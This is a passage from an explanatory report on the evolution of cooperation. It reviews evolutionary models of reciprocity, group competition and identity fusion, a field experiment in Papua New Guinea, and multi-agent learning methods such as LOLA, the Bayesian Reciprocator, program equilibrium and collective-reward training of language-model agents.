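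Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that Zefferman had independently replicated their result. This is true of the part of his work that used only their two strategies, but the two sides disagree about what happens with more strategies. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, also disputed the supposed bias towards cooperation.

### Favouritism based on arbitrary tags

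Delton's model has no groups, so shared membership could matter in it only as a clue that two people will meet again. Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006) instead models players with group markers but no memory or reputation.

In one model, players live on a grid. Each has one of four colours and two inherited rules, one for whether to help neighbours of the same colour and one for whether to help neighbours of other colours. Helping slightly lowers the helper's chance of reproducing and raises the recipient's by three times as much. Offspring live next to their parents and usually inherit their colour and rules. After many generations, about three quarters of the players helped only their own colour, compared with the quarter we would expect by chance.

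The colours have no meaning at first, and nobody returns favours. A colour becomes useful because neighbours who share it are often relatives, and so tend to follow the same rules. This is the process Macy described, in which a rule spreads by leading its carriers to help each other. It might also explain why people respond to minimal groups, although a label assigned by an experimenter doesn't indicate who shares your rules.

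But *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* found that more cooperation evolves when the groups are removed from the model. If offspring stay close to their parents, most neighbours are relatives, so helping everyone nearby can succeed without any tags. Hammond and Axelrod's model shows how favouritism could have evolved without conscious loyalty or calculation, but it doesn't show that cooperation depends on favouritism.

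### Reciprocity and competition between groups

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, combine reciprocity and group competition in one model. Two players each receive an endowment. The first gives any part of hers to the second, who then gives back any part of his own endowment. The recipient of each gift gets double the amount given. A strategy specifies how much to give at the start and how to respond to the partner's latest gift.

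The example below shows the main kinds of response when each player has 10 tokens per round. The amounts are what a player gives before doubling, and responses to gifts between 0 and 10 lie on a straight line between the two shown.

| Response | After a gift of 0 | After a gift of 10 | Where two such players end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongly escalating** | 9 | 10 | Each gives 10 |
| **Mildly escalating** | 2 | 10 | Each gives 10 |
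| **Ambiguous** | 3 | 7 | Each gives 5 |
| **De-escalating** | 0 | 4 | Each gives nothing |

Efferson and colleagues simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 members each, in three scenarios. In the first, people played only with members of their own group, once or repeatedly, and groups didn't compete. In the second, every game was one-shot, people played with both insiders and outsiders, and groups sometimes competed. The competition could represent a war, a contest for resources, or one culture displacing another. The third scenario was the same as the second except that people played repeatedly with insiders.

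The researchers also varied how often people moved between groups, when in their lives they moved, whether groups kept competing against the same neighbours, and how strongly a group's wealth affected its chance of winning. Together with different starting populations and ranges of possible strategies, these settings made 936 combinations. The researchers simulated 50 populations for each.

#### Why repeated play alone fails

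When people played repeatedly with insiders, escalating strategies often spread at first. Once everyone starts by giving 10 and responds by giving 10, strong and mild escalators behave identically and earn the same 20 tokens per round. Selection therefore barely favours either, and the population drifts at random towards one or the other.

This drift matters once a small mutation produces an ambiguous player. Against a mild escalator, the ambiguous player in the table eventually earns about 17 tokens per round, less than escalators earn with each other, so his strategy can't spread. Against a strong escalator, he earns about 22.5, because he gives about 7 tokens while the escalator continues to give nearly all of hers. Ambiguous players can therefore invade a population of strong escalators.

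Ambiguous players don't last either, because a de-escalating player earns about 15.7 tokens against an ambiguous player, while two ambiguous players earn only 15 each. De-escalators therefore spread, and eventually everyone gives little or nothing.

When Efferson and colleagues excluded ambiguous strategies, cooperation survived. They see no justification for doing so, because ambiguous strategies require people to remember only their partner's last gift. When ambiguous strategies were possible, raising the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, and neither did quadrupling gifts instead of doubling them. Cooperation also failed when players often made mistakes, large or small, in how much they gave.

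#### Why group competition alone fails

Cooperative groups produce more wealth, which could help them displace selfish groups. Within each group, however, selfish members do better than cooperative ones. Migration also keeps mixing the groups until they are too similar for competition between them to have much effect.

When and where people move also affects whether competition between groups favors cooperation. If people move after playing but before their groups compete, they take the gains from cooperation with them, perhaps to a rival group. If a cooperative group wins and its descendants settle next door, the next contest may be between two cooperative groups, which gives cooperation no advantage.

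In the simulations without repeated play, cooperation evolved only if no more than a third of each group migrated per generation, migrants moved before playing, and the outcome of a contest between groups depended very strongly on which group was richer.

#### Why the combination works

Repeated play allows cooperation to spread but can't protect it from drift and ambiguous strategies. Competition between groups does protect it, because a group that has shifted to de-escalation produces less and is more likely to lose to one that still cooperates. This requires only modest differences between groups, which accounted for about 4 to 7 percent of the variation in strategies.

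In many cases, the two forces together produced far more cooperation than the sum of what each produced alone. This sometimes happened even when two thirds of each group migrated, or when all players began selfish. It didn't happen under all conditions, but the conditions didn't have to be as delicately combined as they did for group competition alone.

The strategies that evolved were generous and escalating towards insiders, and stingy and de-escalating towards outsiders. The behaviour towards outsiders need not reflect hostility. Games with outsiders had little effect on how many offspring a player left, so selection on responses to generous outsiders was weak, and those responses drifted to middling levels.

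### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues tested this prediction with the Ngenika and the Perepka, two groups of farmers who live about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The researchers chose the region because state institutions have little influence there. Each group knew of the other, but nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Helen Bernhard, one of the researchers, had lived in the area for 15 years and spoke the local language.

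The participants played the same game as in the model, but only once. Each received 5 kina, roughly half of a high daily wage for a labourer. First movers could give any whole number of kina. Before learning the actual gift, second movers stated how much they would give back for each possible gift. The game was anonymous except that each player knew the other's group.

The 73 first movers gave much more to insiders than to outsiders, and the odds of a larger gift were about six times as high for insiders. The 70 second movers gave back more after larger gifts from either group, but they were more generous to insiders throughout. They tended to return more than an insider had given and less than an outsider had given. This matches the pattern in the third scenario, which neither force reliably produced on its own.

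The second movers' choices are especially hard to explain by an expected return. They had no further dealings in the game, so anything they gave back was a loss. They also chose a response to each possible gift, so they can't have favoured insiders merely because they expected larger gifts from them. Still, both players knew when they shared a group, and Yamagishi would point out that a second mover may have cared what a fellow member would think of her. A condition in which only the second mover knew they shared a group would have tested this.

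The match with the model is also weaker evidence about evolution than it appears. The participants dealt repeatedly with members of their own group and rarely with the other group, so they could have learned to treat the two differently rather than inheriting the tendency. And since the study involved only two groups, we don't know how common this combination of responses is elsewhere.

### How strong identification could survive

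Some people identify with a group so strongly that they will risk their lives for it. Psychologists have linked this sacrifice to identity fusion, a visceral feeling of oneness with a group in which personal identity stays strong and merges with the group's. Whitaker, Colombo and Dunham (2021), in *The evolution of strongly-held group identities through agent-based cooperation*, asked how identity fusion could evolve among people who are neither relatives nor old friends.

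Their model is based on indirect reciprocity. In a population of 100, players repeatedly decide whether to pay 0.7 to give someone else 1. They look at the other person's reputation, which rises when he helps and falls when he refuses someone at least as reputable as himself. Each player also has a fusion level *f* between 0 and 1, and players with any fusion see a fused person's reputation as

(1 − *f*) × personal reputation + *f* × group reputation.

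At the end of each generation, players tend to copy the strategies and fusion levels of those who earned the most.

Sharing a reputation lets shirkers hide their poor personal reputations. If a man has a personal reputation of −3, his group has one of 4, and his fusion level is 0.75, others see a reputation of 2.25. In the basic model, cooperation and fusion therefore rose together until shirkers spread, and then both collapsed.

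Whitaker and colleagues prevented this by making fused players sensitive to hypocrisy. A player regards another as a hypocrite if the other is at least as fused but has a worse record of supporting the group's reputation. The player may then refuse to help the hypocrite, refuse to copy him, or both. When players did both, average cooperation and average fusion exceeded 85 percent across a wide range of conditions. If fused players also tended to seek each other out, it was enough for the most fused to police the rest.

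In this model, strong identification survives because it brings help from others, so a mechanism from the theory of self-interest sustains group identity. Members act individually to protect a reputation they all depend on.

However, Whitaker and colleagues built the sensitivity to hypocrisy into their players, so the model doesn't explain where that sensitivity came from. Fusion wasn't necessary for cooperation, since players with only personal reputations cooperate readily in the underlying model. Fusion declined and cooperation rose when fused players often misjudged each other's records and refused to help or copy supposed hypocrites. The model also does little to explain why people die for a group, since its players give up small amounts and expect to receive more from others, while a soldier who dies can't receive anything in return.

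### Whether selection between groups is necessary

Krasnow and Delton think reciprocity, reputation and help for relatives can explain human cooperation without selection between groups. Their best argument is that generosity evolved in the simulations by Delton and colleagues, which had no groups and therefore no competition between groups. Even supporters of group selection accept that people have an evolved psychology for exchanging favours, so the explanation needs only that psychology and some uncertainty about the future.

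They make a similar case about punishment, which each member of a group would rather leave to the others. Earlier models had divided people into those who punish and those who don't. In simulations that Krasnow and Delton ran with others, people varied in how likely they were to punish, and a modest willingness to punish evolved in groups of up to 25. Punishing benefited the punisher because punished free riders afterwards behaved better towards the punisher too.

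The strongest argument on the other side starts from the folk theorem, which allows many equilibria in repeated games. Zefferman argues that groups would therefore have settled on different norms, and that people who learned the local norm would have done better than those who cooperated automatically. If groups with more cooperative norms then displaced the others, selection between groups would explain why cooperation became common. In simulations by Efferson and colleagues, repeated play didn't even preserve cooperation once it had spread.

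Krasnow and Delton doubted in 2016 that group selection had ever made a distinctive prediction that proved correct. The pattern in Papua New Guinea is a candidate, though a habit learned from everyday dealings could also produce it. Efferson's result also concerns only reciprocity between two people. The players couldn't ask others about a partner or switch to a better one, so the result leaves out reputation and partner choice, two of the forces on which Krasnow and Delton rely. In the fusion model, cooperation based on personal reputations survives without competition between groups, although its players also have a limited choice of strategies.

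The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that group selection is an illusion, because nothing in a group works like a gene. Whitaker and colleagues suggest how the illusion could arise. In their model, selection acts only on individuals, but those individuals share a reputation, so what benefits one fused member often benefits the others, and the group appears to evolve as a unit. This explanation doesn't apply to Efferson and colleagues' model, in which groups do replace one another. Their account depends on whether ancestral groups replaced one another in the way the model requires. To find out, we would need to know which groups fought each other and who died, as well as how many wars there were.

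## Artificial agents that cooperate out of self-interest

Researchers choose what an artificial agent tries to maximise, whereas nobody can be sure why a farmer clears the village channel. If an agent that maximises only its own payoff learns to cooperate, then self-interest is enough to produce cooperation in that game. Such experiments show what information a selfish agent needs to cooperate and when its cooperation breaks down, though they can't show that people cooperate for the same reason.

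Most of these agents use reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase its reward.

### Why selfish learners defect

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) paired selfish learners 100,000 times in a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, as in the standing example. Each learner began with a random strategy for responding to the previous round, then kept trying slight variations and adopted any that earned more against its partner's current strategy. Only about 6 percent of pairs ended up cooperating, and most of the rest settled on mutual defection.

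Cooperation was an equilibrium in this game, but the learners rarely found it. To see why, let *r* be how much more likely your partner is to cooperate next round if you cooperate now instead of defecting. Cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 now and raises your expected payoff in the next round by 2*r*, so in a very long game it is worthwhile only if *r* is greater than 1/2. If your partner plays tit-for-tat, *r* is 1. But if your partner's chances of cooperating after you cooperate and after you defect are both random numbers between 0 and 1, *r* exceeds 1/2 in only one case in eight. A new learner therefore usually finds that defecting earns more.

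The same happens to the partner, and each learner also finds that it can save 1 by not returning the other's cooperation. As both stop returning it, *r* falls and cooperation becomes even less worthwhile. Each learner treats the other's policy as fixed, so it never considers that returning cooperation would teach the other to cooperate more.

### Shaping what the other agent learns

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that trains an agent to take account of how its behaviour changes what other agents learn. This kind of training is called opponent shaping, and LOLA was its first form.

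Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. An ordinary or "naive" learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the learning step it expects the other agent to take next. It assumes that the other agent is a naive learner with learning rate η, so Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂. If each policy has just one parameter, the LOLA agent changes θ₁ in proportion to

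∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The first term is the naive learner's step. The second multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can affect that change.

Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability *r* after agent 2 has cooperated, and never after agent 2 has defected. Agent 2 cooperates with probability *p* in every round. Over a long game with the standing payoffs, their average returns are

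V₁ = 1 + 2*p* − *rp* and V₂ = 1 − *p* + 2*rp*.

Suppose *r* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.5. Agent 1's return falls at a rate of *p*, or 0.5, as *r* rises, so a naive learner would lower *r*. LOLA's second term multiplies η by the rate at which agent 1's return rises with *p*, which is 2 − *r*, or 1.8, and by the rate at which agent 2's incentive to raise *p* grows with *r*, which is 2. With η = 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 1.8 × 2 = 1.8. The total is −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3, so the LOLA agent raises *r* and returns cooperation more often. Once *r* is above 1/2, agent 2 earns more by cooperating and starts learning to cooperate.

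The table shows what Foerster and colleagues' agents earned per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 3 added to every payoff to match this report's running example.

| | Other learns naively | Other uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **You learn naively** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **You use LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

Two LOLA agents each scored close to 2, the score for full cooperation, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. LOLA also scored higher than naive learning whichever method the other agent used, so a selfish designer would choose it. Foerster and colleagues also tried a more elaborate agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it scored 1.83, less than LOLA itself did. But they cautioned that an opponent searching more widely for weaknesses might find a way to exploit LOLA.

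They also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. LOLA normally needs direct access to the other agent's policy parameters. When the agents had to estimate these from behaviour, the figure dropped to about 60 percent.

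LOLA's cooperation also depends on each agent assuming that the other is a naive learner, an assumption that is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself.

### Learning about the partner during the game

Later methods need less information about the other agent. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents could find out which kind of partner they had only from the partner's moves.

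The agents learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect instead when the researchers told them at the start who their partner was, or when they trained only with another learning agent.

To explain this, Weis and colleagues built on the work of Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, and tested the explanation in three steps:

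1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to work out how its partner was playing and switch to the best response within a single game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means returning just enough cooperation to make it worthwhile for the other to cooperate, while taking most of the gains.
3. They had two extorting agents play and learn against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated.

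The formulas for V₁ and V₂ show how extortion works. If agent 1 returns cooperation with probability 0.6, agent 2 does best by always cooperating. Agent 2 then earns 1.2 per round, slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, while agent 1 earns 2.4. An agent that adapts quickly to its partner is therefore easy to exploit. When both agents adapt and try to exploit each other, neither can keep the larger share. This would explain why telling the agents who their partners were prevented cooperation, since they no longer had to learn to adapt during a game.

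This is strong evidence that selfish agents can learn to cooperate without access to each other's policies. But the researchers had to supply a varied set of partners, and the third step was less reliable with a second, more standard learning algorithm. Some pairs trained with that algorithm began to cooperate and then returned to mutual defection.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a computer discover the learning rule itself. After each match, their method, DUOS, uses a summary of the match to change the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. During training, they adjusted the rule to increase the agent's return over 100 matches. DUOS ranked first on average in a tournament of five games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, and also ranked first when each method played against itself.

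The second result is weak evidence that agents cooperate out of self-interest. In 40 percent of DUOS's training, the agent played against itself, and the researchers gave each side the average of their two payoffs. This directly rewarded the agent for cooperating with copies of itself.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, developed an agent that predicts how its partner will respond to each of its actions. It estimates the partner's reward as what it would earn itself if their positions were reversed, and uses this estimate to learn two policies. The cooperative policy maximises the agent's own reward plus α times the partner's estimated reward, and the adversarial one subtracts the partner's reward instead. The agent switches between them depending on whether its partner is cooperating, much as a tit-for-tat player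 would. A single such agent could get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected.

This agent observes only its own reward, but its cooperative policy is a payoff transformation, not a selfish policy. The agent applies it only while its partner cooperates. If α is above 1/2, the agent would cooperate even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the standing payoffs.

The table compares the methods by what each needs to know and what each maximises. It includes M-FOS, an earlier shaping method that Lee and colleagues describe. An M-FOS agent learns over many matches which policy to use next.

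| Method | What the agent needs to know during play | What training maximises |
|---|---|---|
| **LOLA** | The other's policy, payoffs and learning rule | Own return |
| **M-FOS** | Both policies in simple games, or both rewards in the Coin Game | Own return |
| **Weis and colleagues** | What has happened in the game so far | Own return |
| **DUOS** | Its own experience and payoffs | Own return, but the average of both in self-play |
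| **Morri and colleagues** | The state of the game, both players' actions and its own reward | Own return plus or minus the partner's estimated return |

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that tries to infer from other players' actions what they value. It values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff multiplied by *B*, its estimate of the probability that that player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator.

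Suppose helping costs *c* and gives the other player *b*, and let *B* be the chance that the other player is like the Bayesian Reciprocator. The Bayesian Reciprocator helps when *bB* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *B* is greater than *c*/*b*. A selfish player concerned about reputation helps when the chance that a later partner will know what she did exceeds the same threshold.

Suppose Ben is a Bayesian Reciprocator and has just met Anna, who can pay 1 to give him 3. He starts with a probability of 1/2 that she is a Bayesian Reciprocator, 1/4 that she is selfish and 1/4 that she is an altruist who values everyone's payoff equally. If she gives, he can almost rule out that she is selfish, and his estimate that she is like him rises to about 2/3. If she keeps her money, that estimate falls below 5 percent, because a Bayesian Reciprocator or an altruist would have given unless they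 made a mistake. When Ben faces the same choice, he will help Anna only if she gave.

The inference is harder if Ben has already refused to help Anna. Her refusal might then mean that she is selfish, or that she is a Bayesian Reciprocator who thinks Ben is selfish. Ben has to consider what Anna believes about him, what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. The model avoids this endless chain by computing what anyone would conclude from the events both players saw.

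Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated evolution in populations of Bayesian Reciprocators, selfish players and altruists. The costs, benefits and options changed with every interaction, so no fixed rule such as tit-for-tat could apply. Selfish players did best when pairs met only once or twice, but Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met three or more times. Bayesian Reciprocators also succeeded when players never met the same partner twice, if others saw enough of their actions. The same model produces both direct and indirect reciprocity.

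In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed against strategies including tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of it, unconditional defection and an extortion strategy. It was the most common type under nearly all the combinations of game length, error rate and payoffs tested. Cooperation among the fixed strategies broke down once players made mistakes in more than 10 percent of their moves, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still did best at two to three times that rate. A tit-for-tat player reacts to a single defection, but the Bayesian Reciprocator weighs that defection against everything else it has seen, so it readily forgives a partner it has come to trust.

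The Bayesian Reciprocator is not purely self-interested, because it also values other players' payoffs. It doesn't plan for later rounds, so it would cooperate with a trusted partner even in a round that both players knew was the last. But valuing others' payoffs becomes common in these simulations because agents that do so earn more in the long run. In Krasnow and Delton's terms, the deep logic is reciprocity and the surface logic is concern for others.

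That concern extends only to players of its own kind, which makes it resemble group identity. But the members of this group share only their values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that membership is hard to fake as a result, because a player can keep looking like a Bayesian Reciprocator only by behaving like one. By contrast, someone can belong to a village or a platoon and still free ride.

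McAvoy and colleagues also found that a learner can get a higher payoff by not being strictly selfish. Their alternative rule favours strategies that increase the pair's total payoff when the two players are doing about equally well, and strategies that reduce the difference when they are not. Even if both players start by always defecting, this learner begins to cooperate occasionally and then makes its cooperation conditional. Its selfish partner learns that cooperating increases its own payoff. Evolution favoured this rule over selfish learning only if players changed their learning rules much more slowly than their strategies, and favoured selfish learning if both changed at a similar speed.

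### Reputation in the Clean Up game

In the Clean Up game, five players share a small virtual world with an orchard and a polluted river. They earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Anyone can leave the orchard to clean the river, which helps everyone but takes time away from picking apples. Clean Up is a public goods game in which players must also work out when and where to contribute.

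*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 120 people with 120 artificial agents. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike and people saw only their own cleaning record. People cleaned significantly more when identifiable, and their groups earned more apples.

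Ordinary selfish learners don't usually clean the river, so the researchers gave their agents an additional reward for reputation. If *c* is how much an agent has cleaned and *m* is the group's average, this reward is

−α × max(*m* − *c*, 0) − β × max(*c* − *m*, 0),

where α is between 2.4 and 3 and β is between 0.16 and 0.2. An agent loses at least 2.4 for each unit it falls below the average, but no more than 0.2 for each unit above it. With this addition, the agents also cleaned more when they were identifiable. Both people and agents shared the work by taking turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories.

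The similar effect of anonymity is not very surprising, because the reputation reward depends on the agents' information about contributions, which the researchers corrupted in the anonymous condition. The turn-taking is more impressive, since nothing in the reward required it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover. When the player cleaning the river leaves, the others can see that the river will soon become polluted unless one of them takes over.

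These agents seek only their own reward, but that reward includes a penalty for contributing less than others. They clean to avoid the penalty, not to get better treatment from other agents later, so the experiment doesn't show that a good reputation benefits the agent who has it. The human results don't establish a concern for reputation either, because people who could see what others contributed could also have matched it, as conditional cooperators do. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the same experiment, adds that players could punish each other, and that it is easier to punish the right person when everyone has a different colour.

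In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents learn how to judge each other from their own dealings and from gossip. The researchers tested them in a donation game, where players can give up some of their own reward to help one another. Groups of ten cooperated less when the researchers removed either source. With both, they outperformed groups of LOLA agents, which cannot share what they know about a partner.

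### Reading the other agent's program

Artificial agents can do something that people can't, which is let others inspect exactly how they will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this makes cooperation possible between selfish players even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Consider this program:

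*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, both get 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

Having players submit programs solves two problems that troubled Gauthier. His constrained maximizers had to recognise each other by imperfect signs, whereas a program's disposition is written out in full. They also had a reason to defect once the other person had committed to cooperating, but a player can't change its program after submitting it.

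However, the program requires an exact match, so two programs that would make the same choices but differ by a single space would defect against each other. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) proposed a less demanding version, in which agents see only a number that measures how different their policies are. An agent can cooperate if the difference is small enough and defect otherwise. If it changed its policy to defect more often, the difference would grow and its partner might defect too. With the same payoffs as before, an agent gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 if its partner stops cooperating. Defecting therefore leaves it worse off if it makes the partner more than 50 percentage points more likely to defect.

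Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this single number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the other's program. They also showed that agents can learn such policies with simple methods after first being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves.

The agents care only about their own payoffs, but they cooperate with those like themselves and defect against the rest, so an observer could easily mistake their behaviour for group loyalty. People who favour others like themselves may likewise be treating similarity as evidence of what the other person will do.

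### Where these designs break down

Cooperation between selfish agents in repeated games is known to require long horizons, so Foerster and colleagues chose a continuation probability of 0.96 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. Weis and colleagues used a fixed 100 rounds, which they consider long enough for their small neural networks to play as if the game had no end. More capable agents might learn to defect in the last round, and cooperation could then unravel in earlier rounds too.

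Agents also need to see what others did. When players in the Bayesian Reciprocator simulations relied on watching each other's dealings with third parties, selfish players won once 7.5 percent of those observations were wrong. Observers who had seen different things formed different opinions while believing that they agreed. In larger groups, it can also be hard to respond to the right agent. Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players partly because a player who is defected against then knows who did it and can punish only that player.

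Shaping can benefit the shaper at the other agent's expense, as extortion does. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) examined whether agents built on language models could also use it for mutual benefit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff, and the two agents then learned to cooperate. This change removed the shaper's dilemma, so the experiment shows only that an agent that already has reason to want mutual cooperation can shape another agent to cooperate. It does not show that a selfish shaper would choose to do so.

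A selfish agent will stop cooperating if its partner can no longer respond, even after thousands of rounds of cooperation. It should also defect in a one-shot game where neither agent can inspect the other, yet about half of the people in Gächter and colleagues' online experiment cooperated. To build an agent that cooperates in such a game, a designer has to give it habits from other games, a mistaken belief about the current game, or some concern for more than its own reward.

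## Artificial agents that identify with a group

A designer can get cooperation where selfish agents would defect by making each agent treat the group's interest as its own. Researchers have done this by changing how an agent values payoffs, by rewarding every member for the group's result, and by changing how an agent decides what to do.

### An elastic self

Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2022), in *AI and the Sense of Self*, start from the observation that parents work for their children's interests, and patriots for their country's, as if these were part of themselves. They give an artificial agent an "identity set", which contains the agent itself and whatever else it identifies with, such as other agents, groups or a cause. Each member of the set has a distance *d* from the agent, which is 0 for the agent itself. A number *g* between 0 and 1 determines how quickly identification fades with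 distance. If π is the payoff to each member, the agent's utility is

Σ(*g*ᵈ × π) / Σ*g*ᵈ,

where both sums run over the whole identity set.

If the set contains one other agent, at distance 1, the agent gives its own payoff a weight of 1/(1 + *g*) and the other's a weight of *g*/(1 + *g*). Under this payoff transformation, cooperating gives the agent a higher weighted payoff in the standing Prisoner's Dilemma when the other's weight exceeds 1/3, which happens when *g* exceeds 1/2. At greater distances, *g*ᵈ has to exceed 1/2, so cooperation stops abruptly even though identification fades gradually. An agent with *g* = 0.8 would cooperate with a partner at distance 3, where *g*ᵈ is about 0.51, and defect against one at distance 4, where it is about 0.41.

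In Srinivasa and Deshmukh's example, each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. They calculate that cooperation becomes the better choice when *g* passes 1/3, assuming that the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. But if the other player is certain to cooperate, cooperating is better only when *g* is above 2/3, and if the other is certain to defect, it is better whenever *g* is above 1/9. An agent with *g* = 1/2 would therefore cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. Two such agents can't settle on mutual cooperation, because each would then prefer to defect.

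Later work calls this model computational transcendence. *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (Chhabra, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier research showed the model leads agents to behave responsibly in a range of situations, but its own results show a limit in the ultimatum game. In this game, an allocator proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the recipient rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Human allocators most often offer about half, and recipients reject about half of all offers of 20 percent or less.

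By contrast, an allocator with an elastic self values a unit of money at 1 if it keeps the unit and at *g*ᵈ if the recipient gets it. It therefore keeps everything unless *g* = 1, when it doesn't care how they divide the money. The recipient accepts any offer because it identifies with the allocator. With *g* = 1/2 and a distance of 1, it values the outcome at 1/3 even when it gets nothing. Identification gives these agents a reason to increase the total but not to share it, and it makes the recipient easier to exploit.

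Chhabra and colleagues therefore added a fairness threshold. Their agents judge each share by how far it is above or below the threshold, and give a shortfall more weight than an equal surplus. With *g* = 1/2 and a threshold of half the money, the allocator offers an equal split at distance 0 and keeps more as the distance grows. The recipient insists on at least half at every distance. Identification now makes the allocator more generous, but only because the designers also gave it a standard of fairness.

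### A collective reward

A collective reward scheme rewards every agent for the group's result. In the standing Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would receive the pair's total, so a player would get 1 more by cooperating, whatever the other did. An agent with an elastic self and *g* = 1 would also cooperate, but under a collective reward the designer changes the reward itself, so the agent only has to maximise what it receives.

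*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of language-model agents in this way. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. The agents share files and a message board while working on tasks such as writing software, proving theorems or betting on sports. All run on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they differ only in their instructions and what they have seen.

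After each attempt at a task, the researchers add up everything the team earned and compare the total with those from other attempts at the same task. Depending on the result, they make every member's actions more or less likely in future. A specialist who did nothing useful on a successful team therefore gets the same encouragement as the one who solved the problem.

During training, the share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 percent towards 60 percent, and the share in which someone reviewed a teammate's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. A collective reward gives agents good reason to do both, but it may not explain the whole increase, because the time limit also rose from two hours to just over five, which gave later teams more opportunities to help. Isolating the effect of the collective reward would have required training similar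 teams whose members were rewarded individually.

### Cooperation outside the training tasks

Zarov and colleagues also tested the model in social dilemmas and other games that they had not used in training. They compared versions of the model saved between steps 50 and 200 of its training.

In a public goods game, average contributions rose from 49 percent of the maximum at step 50 to 81 percent at step 100, fell to 31 percent at step 150, and recovered to 51 percent by step 200. No agent contributed in the last round in 71 percent of runs from step 150 onwards, compared with 23 percent at step 100. When the agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent. An agent that had fully adopted the group's interest shouldn't need the threat of punishment to contribute, so this behavior looks more like self-interest than group identity.

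In another game, a stag hunt, each of eight agents could hunt a hare for a certain 4 tokens or join a stag hunt that paid more but succeeded only if at least six took part. Over training, the share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned self-interest no more often than before, but they more often mentioned that hunting a hare was safe. They seem to have become less willing to rely on each other.

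The researchers also divided eight agents into two teams and let them spend tokens on themselves, on their own team, on harming the other team, or on a pool that benefited everyone. At step 50, the agents spent 56 percent of their tokens on harming the other team. This fell to about 2 percent around steps 150 to 165, then rose to 10 to 12 percent by the end. The agents kept many of the tokens they no longer spent on harm and gave more to their own team. The shared pool never received more than 1 percent. Training with a collective reward made the agents less hostile to outsiders, but it didn't lead them to treat both teams as one group.

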